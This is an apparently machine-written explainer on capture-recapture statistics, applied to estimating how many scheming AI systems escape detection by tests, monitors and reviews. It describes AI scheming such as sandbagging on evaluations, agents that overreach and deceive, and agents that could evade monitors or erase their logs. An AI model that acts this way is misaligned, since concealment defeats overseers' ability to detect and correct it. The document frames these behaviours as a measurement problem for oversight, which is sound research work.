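# Capture-recapture estimates of hidden deceivers when some are harder to catch and some learn to avoid capture

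## How capture-recapture estimates a number nobody has counted

Capture-recapture is a family of statistical methods for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. An investigator catches some members of the population, marks them, releases them and then catches a second group. The proportion of the second group that is marked indicates what proportion of the population was caught the first time. Ecologists developed the methods for fish, birds and small mammals. Epidemiologists use them to estimate how many cases a disease register has missed and how many people use illegal drugs.

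Investigators of deception face the same problem: they know how many deceivers they caught and want to estimate how many they missed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it with their own systems. Scheming is the covert pursuit, by an AI system, of aims its developers did not intend, while the system appears to comply. For example, a model is scheming if it deliberately does badly on a test because a good score would keep its developers from deploying it. Openly refusing an instruction does not count as scheming. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define the term similarly, as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. *SchemeArena* (2026), which stress-tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), uses a narrower definition that requires a long-term goal of self-protection or of gaining power. The choice of definition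 determines the population to be counted. "Captured" would then mean caught by a test, by a monitor that watches the system at work, or by a later review of what it did.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, one of several lists of catches, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It has 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase its traces would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

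Other counts are larger but less strictly defined. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched public posts on X and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, a category that includes misbehaviour without concealment. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that an observatory run by the same institute had recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026 and expected the true number to be higher, because somebody has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post about it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including unsuccessful attempts.

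None of these figures measures how many incidents went unnoticed, and a rise in them could have more than one cause. The monthly count by Shaffer Shane and colleagues rose from 65 to 319 in five months. They think this may reflect more scheming or heavier use of agents, but allow that people may just have paid more attention and reported more. Capture-recapture is a way to separate the size of a population from the effort spent looking for it. No published study appears to have applied it to scheming AI systems, so the case for or against using it has to rest on the statistical models and on how AI systems behave under observation.

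### The two-occasion estimate

*N* is the unknown size of the population. A capture occasion is one round of trapping, one list, or one detector's pass over the population. Catchability, *p*, is the chance that a given occasion catches a given individual. One occasion catches about *N* × *p* individuals, so a catch of 200 fits a population of 400 with a catchability of 0.5, a population of 1,000 with 0.2, and a population of 10,000 with 0.02. Fewster's *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* calls the single-occasion model useless for estimation because it has two unknowns and one piece of data.

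A second occasion helps because the first has created a group of known size inside the unknown one. Suppose the first occasion catches *n*₁ individuals and the investigator marks them all. The second catches *n*₂, of which *m* already have marks. If marked and unmarked individuals are equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole population:

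*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*

Solving for *N* gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the product of the two catch sizes divided by the number caught both times:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

C. G. Johannes Petersen, who studied plaice in Denmark, stated the principle in 1896. Frederick Lincoln applied it to North American waterfowl in 1930, using leg bands that hunters sent back. He reasoned that hunters had shot about the same percentage of all ducks as of banded ducks, so dividing the total kill by that percentage would give an estimate of the total number of ducks.

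Suppose each individual in a population of 1,000 has a catchability of 0.2 on each of two occasions. The first occasion catches 200, and the investigator marks them. The second also catches 200. Marking does not change catchability, so the second catch includes a fifth of the marked individuals, or 40. The investigator, who does not know the true population size, computes 200 × 200 / 40 and gets 1,000. The two occasions caught only 360 different individuals, 320 once and 40 twice, and missed the other 640.

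The same estimate can be calculated from catchability. On the second occasion, the investigator caught 40 of the 200 marked individuals, a rate of 0.2. If unmarked individuals are caught at the same rate, a second catch of 200 implies a population of 200 / 0.2, or 1,000. Most of the method's possible errors come from this assumption, because the rate is measured on individuals already caught once and then applied to individuals nobody has caught.

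Chance alone also changes the estimate. If the investigator repeated the study in the example, the overlap would typically differ from 40 by about five. An overlap of 35 gives an estimate of 1,143, and an overlap of 45 gives 889. With a catchability of 0.05, the two catches would be about 50 each and would share two or three individuals. Two shared individuals give an estimate of 1,250, and three give 833. If the catches share no individuals, the method gives no estimate.

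### Four assumptions

The standard statement of what the simplest version of the method requires comes from Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, a monograph for wildlife biologists. It has four assumptions:

1. The population is closed.
2. Animals do not lose their marks during the study.
3. The investigator notes and records every mark correctly on every occasion.
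4. Every animal has the same catchability on every occasion, which also means that capture and marking do not change it.

A population is closed if nobody joins or leaves it unrecorded during the study. Recorded losses, such as an animal that dies in a trap, are allowed. If animals both arrive and die during trapping, the estimate will be too high on average.

Lost marks have the same effect, because a recaptured individual without its mark is counted as new. If a quarter of the 200 marked individuals in the example lost their marks, the second catch would show 30 recaptures instead of 40, and the estimate would rise to 1,333. False matches lower the estimate. If ten new individuals were mistaken for marked ones, the recapture count would rise to 50 and the estimate would fall to 800.

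Closure is hard to check from the data. An animal that becomes nearly impossible to catch leaves the same record as one that has died or moved away, and the tests for closure depend on equal catchability. Otis and colleagues therefore thought investigators would have to judge closure mostly from what they know of the animals' biology.

They gave most of their effort to the fourth assumption, equal catchability, because they had concluded that most capture studies do not meet it and that it is an unattainable ideal in natural populations. Lasting differences in catchability between individuals, called heterogeneity, violate this assumption and make the estimate too low. Capture can also violate it by changing behaviour. The estimate is too high when individuals become less likely to be caught again after a first capture (trap-shy), and too low when they become more likely to be caught again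 (trap-happy).

When the occasions are lists instead of traps, the counterpart of a behavioural response is list dependence: being on one list changes the chance of being on another. The search of posts on X has an example. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged 895 credible reports into 698 distinct incidents. The 197 surplus reports look like recaptures, and an analyst might be tempted to use them as such. But some of the incidents went viral, and a post that prompts further posts about the same incident is one capture copied several times. Treating the copies as independent recaptures would inflate the overlap and so make the number of unreported incidents look smaller than it is. (The reports also concern incidents, and a single AI model can be behind many of them.)

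Two capture occasions cannot reveal heterogeneity or a response to capture, though a large difference in size between the two catches can show that catchability changed from one occasion to the next. Two occasions yield three numbers, the two catches and the overlap, and estimating *N* and the catchability on each occasion uses all three, leaving none for a test. Otis and colleagues recommend at least five occasions.

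### Capture histories and the individuals never caught

A typical study of small mammals, as Otis and colleagues describe it, uses 144 live traps set seven metres apart in a square grid. Each day the investigators mark the new animals, note the marks on the others and release them all. This gives each animal a capture history, a record of the occasions on which it was caught. Fewster writes it as a string of ones and zeros, so 00101 stands for an animal caught on the third and fifth of five occasions. Five occasions allow 32 histories, but only 31 can appear in the data, because an animal with the history 00000 was never caught.

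For many purposes a shorter summary is enough. Let *f*₁ be the number of individuals caught exactly once, *f*₂ the number caught exactly twice, and so on. These are the capture frequencies. In the example with two occasions, *f*₁ is 320 and *f*₂ is 40. The number never caught is *f*₀, and the population is the sum of them all:

*N* = *f*₀ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + …

Every term on the right except *f*₀ comes from counting. The difficulty of the method therefore lies in estimating *f*₀, which requires a model of how catchability works.

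In a study of meadow voles in Kansas, for example, the biologist E. Larsen made 149 captures of 106 different voles over five nights of trapping. Otis and colleagues fitted a model in which every vole had the same chance of being caught on every night, and estimated that chance at 0.17. A vole then had a 0.83 chance of escaping on any one night, and a chance of 0.83⁵, or about 0.39, of escaping on all five. The 106 captured voles were therefore about 61 per cent of the population, which puts the total at 173. The other 67 voles were never caught and are inferred from the model.

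In general, the population estimate is the number of individuals caught divided by the estimated chance of catching an individual at least once. If that chance is one in three, each captured animal stands for three in the population. Fewster notes that the model must give every animal the same chance, since the data hold no information about those that escaped every time. This simplification may do little harm with trapped mice, but it is disputed for deceivers, since the ones nobody has caught may have escaped because they are better at hiding.

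The precision of the estimate depends heavily on catchability. For the voles, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 137 to 209. Otis and colleagues also simulated a population of 400 animals, all equally catchable, over five occasions. With a catchability of 0.3, the average interval was 47 animals wide. The width rose to 218 at 0.1 and to 628, more than the whole population, at 0.05. An interval that wide at least shows that the data contain very little information, whereas a narrow interval from the wrong model gives no sign of the problem. The monograph cites a remark by the biologist G. J. Paulik that a roughly correct estimate with low precision is always better than a highly precise wrong one.

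### Eight models

Otis and colleagues relaxed the fourth assumption by following the statistician K. H. Pollock in separating three sources of variation in catchability. Catchability may vary with time, for instance when a cold, rainy day keeps animals in their burrows. It may vary with behaviour, when a first capture frightens an animal or teaches it that traps contain food. It may also vary between individuals, with age, sex, social rank or the number of traps in an animal's home range. Each source can be present or absent, which makes eight models. The letters in the models' names stand for time, behaviour and heterogeneity.

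| Model | What the model lets vary |
|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing: one catchability for every individual on every occasion |
| Mt | Catchability from one occasion to the next, equally for everyone |
| Mb | Catchability after an individual's first capture |
| Mh | Catchability from one individual to another |
| Mtb | Catchability by occasion and after first capture |
| Mth | Catchability by occasion and by individual |
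| Mbh | Catchability by individual and after first capture |
| Mtbh | Catchability by occasion, by individual and after first capture |

M0, the null model, is equivalent to drawing white marbles of the same size from a jar. The investigator scoops some out, paints them black, puts them back, mixes the marbles and scoops again. Mt applies if the scoop is larger on some draws than on others. Mb applies if the paint changes a marble's size, making it easier or harder to pick up. Mh applies if the marbles were different sizes to begin with.

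Different models can give different estimates from the same data. Suppose two occasions catch 100 and 300 individuals, with 30 caught both times. Under Mt, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 1,000. M0 assumes that the two catches differ in size only by chance, so its formula is (*n*₁ + *n*₂)² / 4*m*, which gives 1,333. The catch sizes here are evidence against M0, because chance would hardly ever produce a threefold difference between catches that large. Heterogeneity and behaviour are harder to recognise, and Otis and colleagues proposed statistical tests for choosing among the models.

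They could derive no estimator of *N* for three of the eight models, Mtb, Mth and Mtbh. This gap matters for counting scheming AI systems, which may fall under Mtbh, the model with all three sources of variation. Tests, monitors and reviews differ in how much they catch, so the chance of capture varies by occasion. AI systems may also differ in how well they hide, and a system that has been caught, or retrained after a capture, may behave differently the next time.

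## What theory says when individuals differ in catchability

Differences in catchability make the estimate too low because the first catch contains too many easily caught individuals, and the investigator applies their recapture rate to the whole population. With two capture occasions, a short formula gives the size of the error.

### The bias with two occasions

Suppose each individual has its own catchability, *p*, which is the same on both occasions and does not change after capture. Let μ be the average of *p* over the population and σ its standard deviation. In a large population, each occasion catches about *N* × μ individuals. An individual with catchability *p* has a chance of *p*² of appearing in both catches, so the overlap is about *N* times the average of *p*². By the definition of the variance, that average is μ² + σ². The Lincoln-Petersen estimate therefore tends to

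(*N*μ)² / (*N*(μ² + σ²)) = *N* / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the average, σ/μ. If everyone has the same catchability, CV is zero and the estimate tends to *N*. Otherwise it tends to something smaller.

A larger population reduces the chance error in the estimate but not this bias. More trapping of the same kind does not reduce the bias either, because doubling everyone's catchability doubles both μ and σ and leaves their ratio unchanged.

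As a running example, take a population of 1,000 in which 200 individuals have a catchability of 0.5 and the other 800 have 0.05. Each occasion catches 100 of the easy individuals and 40 of the hard ones, 140 in all. Both occasions catch 52 of the same individuals, 50 easy and two hard, so the estimate is 140 × 140 / 52, or 377, instead of 1,000. With μ = 0.14 and σ = 0.18, CV² is 1.65, and the formula also gives 1,000 / 2.65, or 377.

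On the second occasion, the investigator caught 52 of the 140 marked individuals, a rate of 0.37, and 88 of the 860 unmarked ones, a rate of 0.10. The investigator can calculate the first rate but not the second, which depends on the unknown number of unmarked individuals. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the population size would run from about 310 to 440, far below the true 1,000, because it allows for chance in how many individuals are caught twice but assumes that everyone is equally easy to catch.

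A change in how well individuals hide can also look like a change in how many there are. If the catchability of the 800 fell from 0.05 to 0.025, the estimate would drop from 377 to 285, although nobody had left the population.

### Which populations give the largest error

The error grows as more individuals are hard to catch, but shrinks again when nearly everyone is. With the shares swapped, so that 800 individuals have a catchability of 0.5 and 200 have 0.05, the estimate is much better, at 838. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of hard-to-catch individuals in a population of 1,000 with the same two catchabilities.

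| Individuals with *p* = 0.05 | Expected size of each catch | Expected overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 410 | 200.5 | 838 |
| 500 | 275 | 126.3 | 599 |
| 800 | 140 | 52 | 377 |
| 909 | 91 | 25 | 331 |
| 990 | 54.5 | 5.0 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 1,000 |

The bias comes from differences in catchability between individuals. If everyone is equally hard to catch, the estimate is unbiased but very imprecise. The bias is worst when a small minority is easy to catch and supplies most of the recaptures. In the fifth row, 91 of the 1,000 individuals are easy to catch, and they account for about nine-tenths of the recaptures.

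There is a limit to the damage if the investigator knows the range of catchability. Suppose every *p* lies between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*. Then (*p* − *a*)(*b* − *p*) cannot be negative, which means that *p*² is at most (*a* + *b*)*p* − *ab*. Averaged over the population, the mean of *p*² is at most (*a* + *b*)μ − *ab*. The estimate, as a fraction of *N*, therefore cannot tend below μ² / ((*a* + *b*)μ − *ab*). This expression is smallest when μ is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), and its value there is

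4*ab* / (*a* + *b*)²

The estimate reaches this floor when the population has only the two extreme types and the hard-to-catch share is *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.5, that share is 91 per cent and the floor is 33 per cent of *N*.

The lower limit on the estimate depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*. If the easiest individuals to catch are twice as catchable as the hardest, the estimate cannot tend to less than 89 per cent of *N*. At a ratio of 100 the limit is about 4 per cent, and it approaches zero as *a* does. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the investigator's knowledge of how catchable the hardest individuals are, which is usually unknown for deceivers.

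The downward bias also occurs with more than two capture occasions. Hwang and Huggins (2005), in *An examination of the effect of heterogeneity*, call it part of the folklore of capture-recapture, based on experience and simulation and often attributed to individuals with low catchability. They proved it for a general class of estimators that divide the number of individuals caught by the estimated probability of catching an individual at least once. They also found that adding a few unusual individuals to an otherwise uniform population lowers the estimate, even if the newcomers are easier to catch than everyone else.

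A few easily caught individuals can bias an estimate more than a few hard-to-catch ones. If 990 individuals have a catchability of 0.1 and ten have 0.5, the two-occasion estimate is 872 instead of 1,000, because those ten account for a fifth of the overlap. If the ten had a catchability of 0.02 instead, the estimate would be 994. A few deceivers who trip every detector would distort a count in the same way, by making the detectors look better than they are.

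### Two different detectors

So far the two occasions have been alike, as when an investigator sets the same traps twice. Two different detectors need not find the same individuals easy. Let *p*₁ be an individual's chance of capture by the first detector and *p*₂ its chance with the second, with averages μ₁ and μ₂. The expected overlap is now *N* times the average of *p*₁ × *p*₂. That average equals μ₁μ₂ plus the covariance of the two catchabilities, which is positive if the individuals that one detector finds easy tend to be easy for the other as well. The estimate tends to

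*N* / (1 + covariance / (μ₁μ₂))

With identical detectors the covariance is simply σ², and the earlier formula returns. Positive covariance gives an undercount and negative covariance an overcount.

A hypothetical case of negative covariance has 1,000 scheming AI systems and two monitors, one that reads a system's written reasoning and one that sees only its actions. Half the systems are careless in their reasoning and careful in their actions, so the first monitor has a 0.4 chance of catching each one and the second has a 0.1 chance. For the other half, the chances are reversed. Each monitor catches 250 systems, but only 40 are caught by both, which gives an estimate of 1,563.

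If the covariance is zero, there is no bias, however much individuals differ in their exposure to one of the detectors. Suppose the first detector catches the 200 and the 800 of the running example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, while the second catches everyone with probability 0.14. Each catches 140 on average, with an average overlap of 19.6, so the estimate is 1,000. The second detector can miss most of the population without causing bias, as long as it misses all types equally. This is a reason to add a random audit to any set of detectors. Random selection is not enough, though, because a deceiver who can also fool the examiner is still harder to catch than one who cannot.

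Two lists are not enough to estimate the covariance, because a large overlap may mean that the population is small or that both detectors favour the same individuals. In *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*, Wesson et al. (2022) note that an analyst needs at least three lists to model dependence between them. For two lists, Chen's *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance* fixes the unknown dependence at a series of values and calculates the population size for each. In the running example, the estimate must be multiplied by 1 + CV², which is 2.65. An analyst who thought this factor might lie between 1 and 3 would report a population between 377 and 1,131. That range contains the true value, but it comes from the analyst's judgement about the detectors, and more data would not narrow it.

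### Grouping individuals by what is known about them

If the investigator can see what makes some individuals harder to catch, the simplest fix is to estimate each group separately. In the running example, the easy group yields two catches of 100 with an overlap of 50, which gives an estimate of 200. The hard group yields two catches of 40 with an overlap of two, which gives 800. The total of 1,000 is correct, but most of it depends on just two recaptured individuals. With one recapture, the estimate for the hard group would be 1,600, and with three it would be 533.

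Statisticians now often replace the groups with a regression in which catchability depends on recorded characteristics (covariates), such as age or sex. *Maximum likelihood abundance estimation from capture-recapture data when covariates are missing* (2025) extends this to studies where some characteristics were not recorded. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) uses a person's characteristics to estimate the chance that they appear on at least one of several lists, and applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

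Such methods replace the assumption of equal catchability with weaker ones. The Gaza method first assumes that whether a characteristic is missing depends only on what the lists do record. It also assumes that there is no dependence involving all the lists at once, which is the most complex form. With just two lists, this second assumption would mean that the lists are independent among people with the same characteristics.

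Grouping removes only the differences that the characteristics explain. The bias formula still applies within each group, using that group's CV. A company could sort its AI agents by model or by type of task, but agents in the same class might still differ in how well they conceal what they do, which is not recorded.

### The jackknife

Other corrections use only the capture histories and need more than two capture occasions. Burnham and Overton (1978), in *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary*, treated the catchabilities as a random sample from an unknown distribution of any shape. This is model Mh. They showed that under this model the capture frequencies, which are the numbers of individuals caught once (*f*₁), twice (*f*₂) and so on, contain all the information in the histories about *N*, so the order of the captures doesn't matter.

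Their estimator uses the jackknife, a technique for reducing bias by leaving out part of the data and observing how much the result changes. It starts from *S*, the number of different individuals caught in *t* occasions, which underestimates *N* by an amount that shrinks as *t* grows. The jackknife assumes that this shortfall can be written as a series in 1/*t*, 1/*t*² and so on.

Now leave out one occasion. The only individuals to disappear from the count are those caught on that occasion and on no other. Averaged over all the occasions that could be left out, the loss is *f*₁ / *t*, so *t* − 1 occasions catch *S* − *f*₁ / *t* individuals on average. Combining the two counts as *t* × *S* − (*t* − 1) × (*S* − *f*₁ / *t*) cancels the 1/*t* term and leaves the first-order jackknife:

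*N* = *S* + *f*₁(*t* − 1) / *t*

Leaving out two occasions at a time cancels the next term as well. The second-order formula, which appears in the documentation of *jackknife*, a function for the statistical language R, is

*N* = *S* + *f*₁(2*t* − 3) / *t* − *f*₂(*t* − 2)² / (*t*(*t* − 1))

With five occasions, the running example has an expected *S* of 375, *f*₁ of 194 and *f*₂ of 80. A model that assumes equal catchability would estimate the population at about 439. The jackknife estimate is 530 at first order and rises to 611, 657 and 679 at second, third and fourth order. Even the fourth-order estimate is well below the true population of 1,000, because a correction built from a few terms in 1/*t* is too small to account for the 625 individuals who were never caught.

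Higher-order jackknife estimators have less bias in theory but more chance error. In *Robust estimation of population size when capture probabilities vary among animals*, Burnham and Overton (1979) provided tests for choosing the order and judged the procedure robust to the moderate variation in catchability that short live-trapping studies may encounter.

The jackknife became the most commonly used estimator for model Mh. Ashbridge and Goudie (2000), in *Coverage-Adjusted Estimators for Mark-Recapture in Heterogeneous Populations*, thought it was popular partly because of how statisticians had compared estimators. They simulated populations of 100 with different averages and coefficients of variation (CVs) of catchability. The jackknife did very well over five occasions when the average was 0.12 and the CV was 0.38, but its mean estimate was 66 when the average was 0.067 and the CV was 0.72.

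Yet in that second case the jackknife was the best estimator by the usual criterion, the root mean square error, which combines bias and scatter in one figure. Its estimates were about a third too low, but their standard deviation was only 13. Another estimator, which divides *S* by one minus the share of all captures that are of individuals caught just once, averaged 98 with a standard deviation of 54. Ashbridge and Goudie preferred an estimate that is right on average, even if it is more scattered. For a count of hidden deceivers that seems the sounder choice, since a narrow range around too low a number would give false reassurance.

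They also considered estimating the average and the CV first and then picking the estimator that suits those values, but rejected the idea because the CV appears to be at least as hard to estimate as *N*.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao took a different approach, which was to estimate the least number of individuals that the study could have missed. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, was concerned with studies in which most of the captured individuals turn up only once or twice, where the jackknife usually falls short. Her estimate is

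*N* = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The derivation starts from the expected capture frequencies. An individual with catchability *p* escapes all *t* occasions with a chance of (1 − *p*)*ᵗ*. Summed over the population, the three frequencies that matter are:

- expected *f*₀ = sum of (1 − *p*)*ᵗ*
- expected *f*₁ = *t* × sum of *p*(1 − *p*)*ᵗ*⁻¹
- expected *f*₂ = ½*t*(*t* − 1) × sum of *p*²(1 − *p*)*ᵗ*⁻²

The terms in the second sum are the geometric means of the terms in the first and third: multiply (1 − *p*)*ᵗ* by *p*²(1 − *p*)*ᵗ*⁻², take the square root, and the result is *p*(1 − *p*)*ᵗ*⁻¹. For sums related in this way, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the first times the third is at least the square of the second. Rearranged, this gives

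expected *f*₀ ≥ ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × (expected *f*₁)² / (2 × expected *f*₂)

Chao's inequality holds for any distribution of catchability. Chao derived the 1987 formula for a large number of capture occasions, *t*, and low catchabilities, so it leaves out the factor (*t* − 1) / *t*. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) includes that factor.

They also give a more intuitive argument, based on work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good on rare elements in wartime ciphers. On one more occasion, the investigator would catch about *f*₁ / *t* new individuals. Dividing that number by the average catchability of the unseen individuals would give *f*₀, but nobody can measure that average. The average for individuals caught exactly once can be estimated from the data, and is about 2*f*₂ / ((*t* − 1)*f*₁). The unseen individuals are presumably no easier to catch than these,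 so using this average instead can only make the estimate of *f*₀ too small, and it gives the same bound.

In the running example with five occasions, the 1987 formula adds 237 to the 375 individuals caught, for a total of 611. With the extra factor, the total is 564. Chao and Colwell describe a later refinement that also uses the numbers caught three and four times, which raises this to 595. All three figures are valid lower bounds, but they are far below 1,000. The individuals caught once have an average catchability of 0.12, whereas those never caught have an average of about 0.05. The easy group also supplies 62 or 63 of the 80 individuals caught twice, and a large *f*₂ lowers the estimated number missed.

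With more occasions, the bound in this example would no longer be too low. After twenty occasions, almost every member of the easy group has been caught many times, so the group adds almost nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂. Those frequencies then come almost entirely from the hard group, whose members are all alike, and the bound with its extra factor is 1,000. Chao and Colwell state that, in general, the bound is nearly unbiased if the individuals never caught and those caught once have the same average catchability, however much the easily caught individuals vary. If the hard group contained a few moderately good hiders and many excellent ones, the bound would again be too low.

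Chao tested the formula on simulated populations. One had 400 individuals, half with a catchability of 0.02 and half with 0.08. She ran 100 trials for each number of occasions and recorded the interval coverage, the share of trials in which the stated 95 per cent interval contained the true number. The coverage shown for her method is for the interval she recommended, whose lower limit is never below the number of individuals caught.

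| Occasions | Jackknife, average estimate | Jackknife, interval coverage | Chao, average estimate | Chao, interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 229 | 0% | 405 | 95% |
| 7 | 310 | 17% | 357 | 91% |
| 10 | 340 | 70% | 355 | 88% |

With five occasions, the jackknife's interval never contained the true number. Chao's average of 405 was very close to the true number, but partly by luck. Her formula gives only 355 when applied to the expected frequencies for this population. The average in the trials was higher because *f*₂ is about 11, and dividing by such a small, variable number sometimes produces a very large estimate. The average standard error was correspondingly large, at 132. With ten occasions, *f*₂ is larger, extreme estimates are rarer, and the average is closer to the bound.

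The same effect was stronger in another of her populations, which had 200 individuals with an average catchability of 0.05. Many had a catchability close to zero. Her average estimate fell from 193 with five capture occasions to 152 with ten, and the interval coverage fell from 86 to 74 per cent. The extra data made the estimate more precise but moved it towards a number that was too low.

The formula can also give too high an estimate. It squares *f*₁, the number of individuals caught exactly once, so doubling *f*₁ would quadruple the estimated number missed. *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture-recapture data* (2025) addresses data in which more individuals appear exactly once than the model of catchability predicts. This can happen when individuals avoid the traps after a first capture. The inequality assumes that capture leaves catchability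 unchanged, so it does not cover that case, and the supposed lower bound can exceed the true number.

### Mixture and beta models

To estimate *N* rather than just bound it, an investigator has to assume something about how catchability is distributed. Finite mixture models, which S. Pledger proposed for this purpose in 2000, assume that the population consists of a few groups and that everyone within a group is equally easy to catch. The investigator does not know who belongs to which group. A model with two groups has four unknowns: the two catchabilities, the share of the population in the first group, and *N*.

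Each group's catchability determines the binomial probability that a member is caught exactly *k* times in *t* occasions. The model averages these probabilities across the groups, weighted by their shares of the population. A computer searches for the catchabilities and shares that make the observed frequencies most probable. Those values also give the probability of never being caught, *P*₀, and the population estimate is *S* / (1 − *P*₀).

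A two-group model fitted to the running example's expected frequencies over five occasions would recover the true 1,000, because the population consists of two groups, each uniform in catchability. The jackknife and Chao's bound assume less, and their estimates fall several hundred short. The two-group model does better because its assumption is true here, but the investigator would have to make that assumption without being able to learn it from the data.

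The main alternative is the beta-binomial model. It gives each individual its own catchability, assumed to be drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. Depending on those parameters, the curve can have a single peak, slope away from zero or peak at both ends. The fitted curve again gives the chance that an individual is never caught, which in turn gives the estimate of *N*.

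Pledger compared the two approaches by simulation in 2005 and found that each did better in some populations, according to the summary in Gosky and Sanqui's *A Simulation Study on Increasing Capture Periods* (2019). The two-group model's estimates were too low when many individuals had a catchability near zero. The beta-binomial model tended to give estimates that were too high when the true distribution of catchability was strongly skewed. If a few deceivers are careless and most are very hard to catch, the population could have both features, and the choice of model could determine whether the estimate is too low or too high.

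Fitting both models and keeping the one that better matches the observed frequencies may not give a valid estimate. Dorazio and Royle (2003), in *Mixture models for estimating the size of a closed population*, fitted three kinds of model to recaptures of snowshoe hares and counts of bird species, and the estimates depended on the distribution they assumed. Their simulations showed that the usual measures of fit do not reliably identify a model that gives valid estimates, and they advised investigators to choose a model using prior knowledge of why individuals differ. The difficulty is one of principle, because Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, proved that different distributions can produce identical data and imply different population sizes.

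## Why the data cannot show how many are nearly uncatchable

Two populations of very different sizes can produce the same capture record. Over two occasions, the 1,000 individuals of the running example produce on average 176 individuals caught once and 52 caught twice. A population of 377 individuals who all have a catchability of 0.371 produces the same averages. An investigator with this record has caught 228 different individuals and missed 772 if the first population is the real one, or 149 if the second is.

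A third capture occasion would distinguish these two populations, but other pairs would still be indistinguishable. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that this problem is general to model Mh, in which catchability varies between individuals. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Under Mh, population size is not identifiable unless the investigator assumes something about how catchability is distributed, and the investigator cannot test that assumption with the capture histories.

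### Proportional moments

The proof uses the moments of the distribution of catchability. The first moment is the average of *p* over the population, the second is the average of *p*², and so on. An individual's chance of being caught exactly *x* times in *t* occasions is the number of ways to choose *x* occasions out of *t*, multiplied by

*p*ˣ(1 − *p*)*ᵗ*⁻ˣ

Expanding this expression gives a sum of powers of *p*, from *p*ˣ to *pᵗ*. Averaging over the population turns each power into a moment, so the expected capture frequencies *f*₁ to *fₜ* depend only on *N* and the first *t* moments. With two occasions, for example, expected *f*₂ is *N* times the second moment, and expected *f*₁ is 2*N* times the difference between the first and second moments.

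If another distribution's first *t* moments are all multiplied by the same factor *c* < 1, the chances of being caught once, twice and so on up to *t* times are also multiplied by *c*. A population 1/*c* times as large then produces exactly the same expected frequencies *f*₁ to *f*ₜ. The expected *f*₀ differs, because (1 − *p*)*ᵗ* begins with the constant 1 when multiplied out and so the chance of never being caught does not shrink by *c*, but nobody observes *f*₀.

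The simplest way to shrink every moment equally is to add individuals with a catchability of zero. If 100 uncatchable individuals join 900 others, every moment falls by a tenth and the data do not change. Link notes that analysts usually dismiss this well-known case by saying that they only estimate the observable part of the population. But his result also covers populations in which everyone can be caught. The statistician R. Huggins had considered requiring that every animal have at least some fixed chance of being caught during the study, which might have restored identifiability. Link's first example shows that this condition is not enough.

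### Link's three examples

The first example has six capture occasions. In one population, catchability is spread evenly between 0.0085 and 0.76. The other consists of three groups with catchabilities of about 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69, which make up 35, 41 and 24 per cent of the animals. Every animal in either population has at least a 5 per cent chance of being caught at some point. Among the animals caught, the percentages caught once, twice and so on match to six decimal places in the two populations, with 23.1 per cent caught once and 22.9 per cent caught twice. If the study caught 100 animals, it would have missed 22 in the first population and 15 in the second. The totals of 122 and 115 are close, so this example proves the principle but gives little idea of how large the error can be.

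The second example has five occasions. The error is large, and analysts use both distributions in practice. One is the logit-normal, in which the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) follows a normal distribution, here with a mean of −1.75 and a standard deviation of 2. The other is the beta distribution that comes closest to producing the same data. The table shows what each implies for every 100 animals caught.

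| Times caught | Logit-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never | 83 | 156 |

Even with 1,000 animals caught, the expected frequencies would differ by only about one animal, far less than the variation due to chance. The two curves differ mainly near zero. Catchability is below 0.01 for about 8 per cent of the logit-normal population and about a third of the beta population. An animal with a catchability of 0.01 has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught during the study, so the data contain very little information about the part of the curve near zero, which matters most.

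The third example compares a uniform distribution, in which every catchability from 0 to 1 is equally common, with a wavy curve that rises steeply near zero. Link built the curve so that its first nine moments are exactly 14/15 of the uniform ones. The two distributions therefore produce identical data in any study of up to nine occasions. An analyst who assumes the uniform distribution when the wavy one is true will underestimate the number missed by a factor of

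14 / (*t* + 15)

With five trapping occasions and 100 animals caught, the analyst would estimate that 20 were missed, when the true number is about 29. With nine occasions, the estimate is 11 and the true number is 19. More trapping reduces the number missed but makes the estimate of that number proportionally less accurate. The error in the total is always one part in fifteen, which an ecologist might tolerate, but someone counting undetected deceivers would care more about the number missed.

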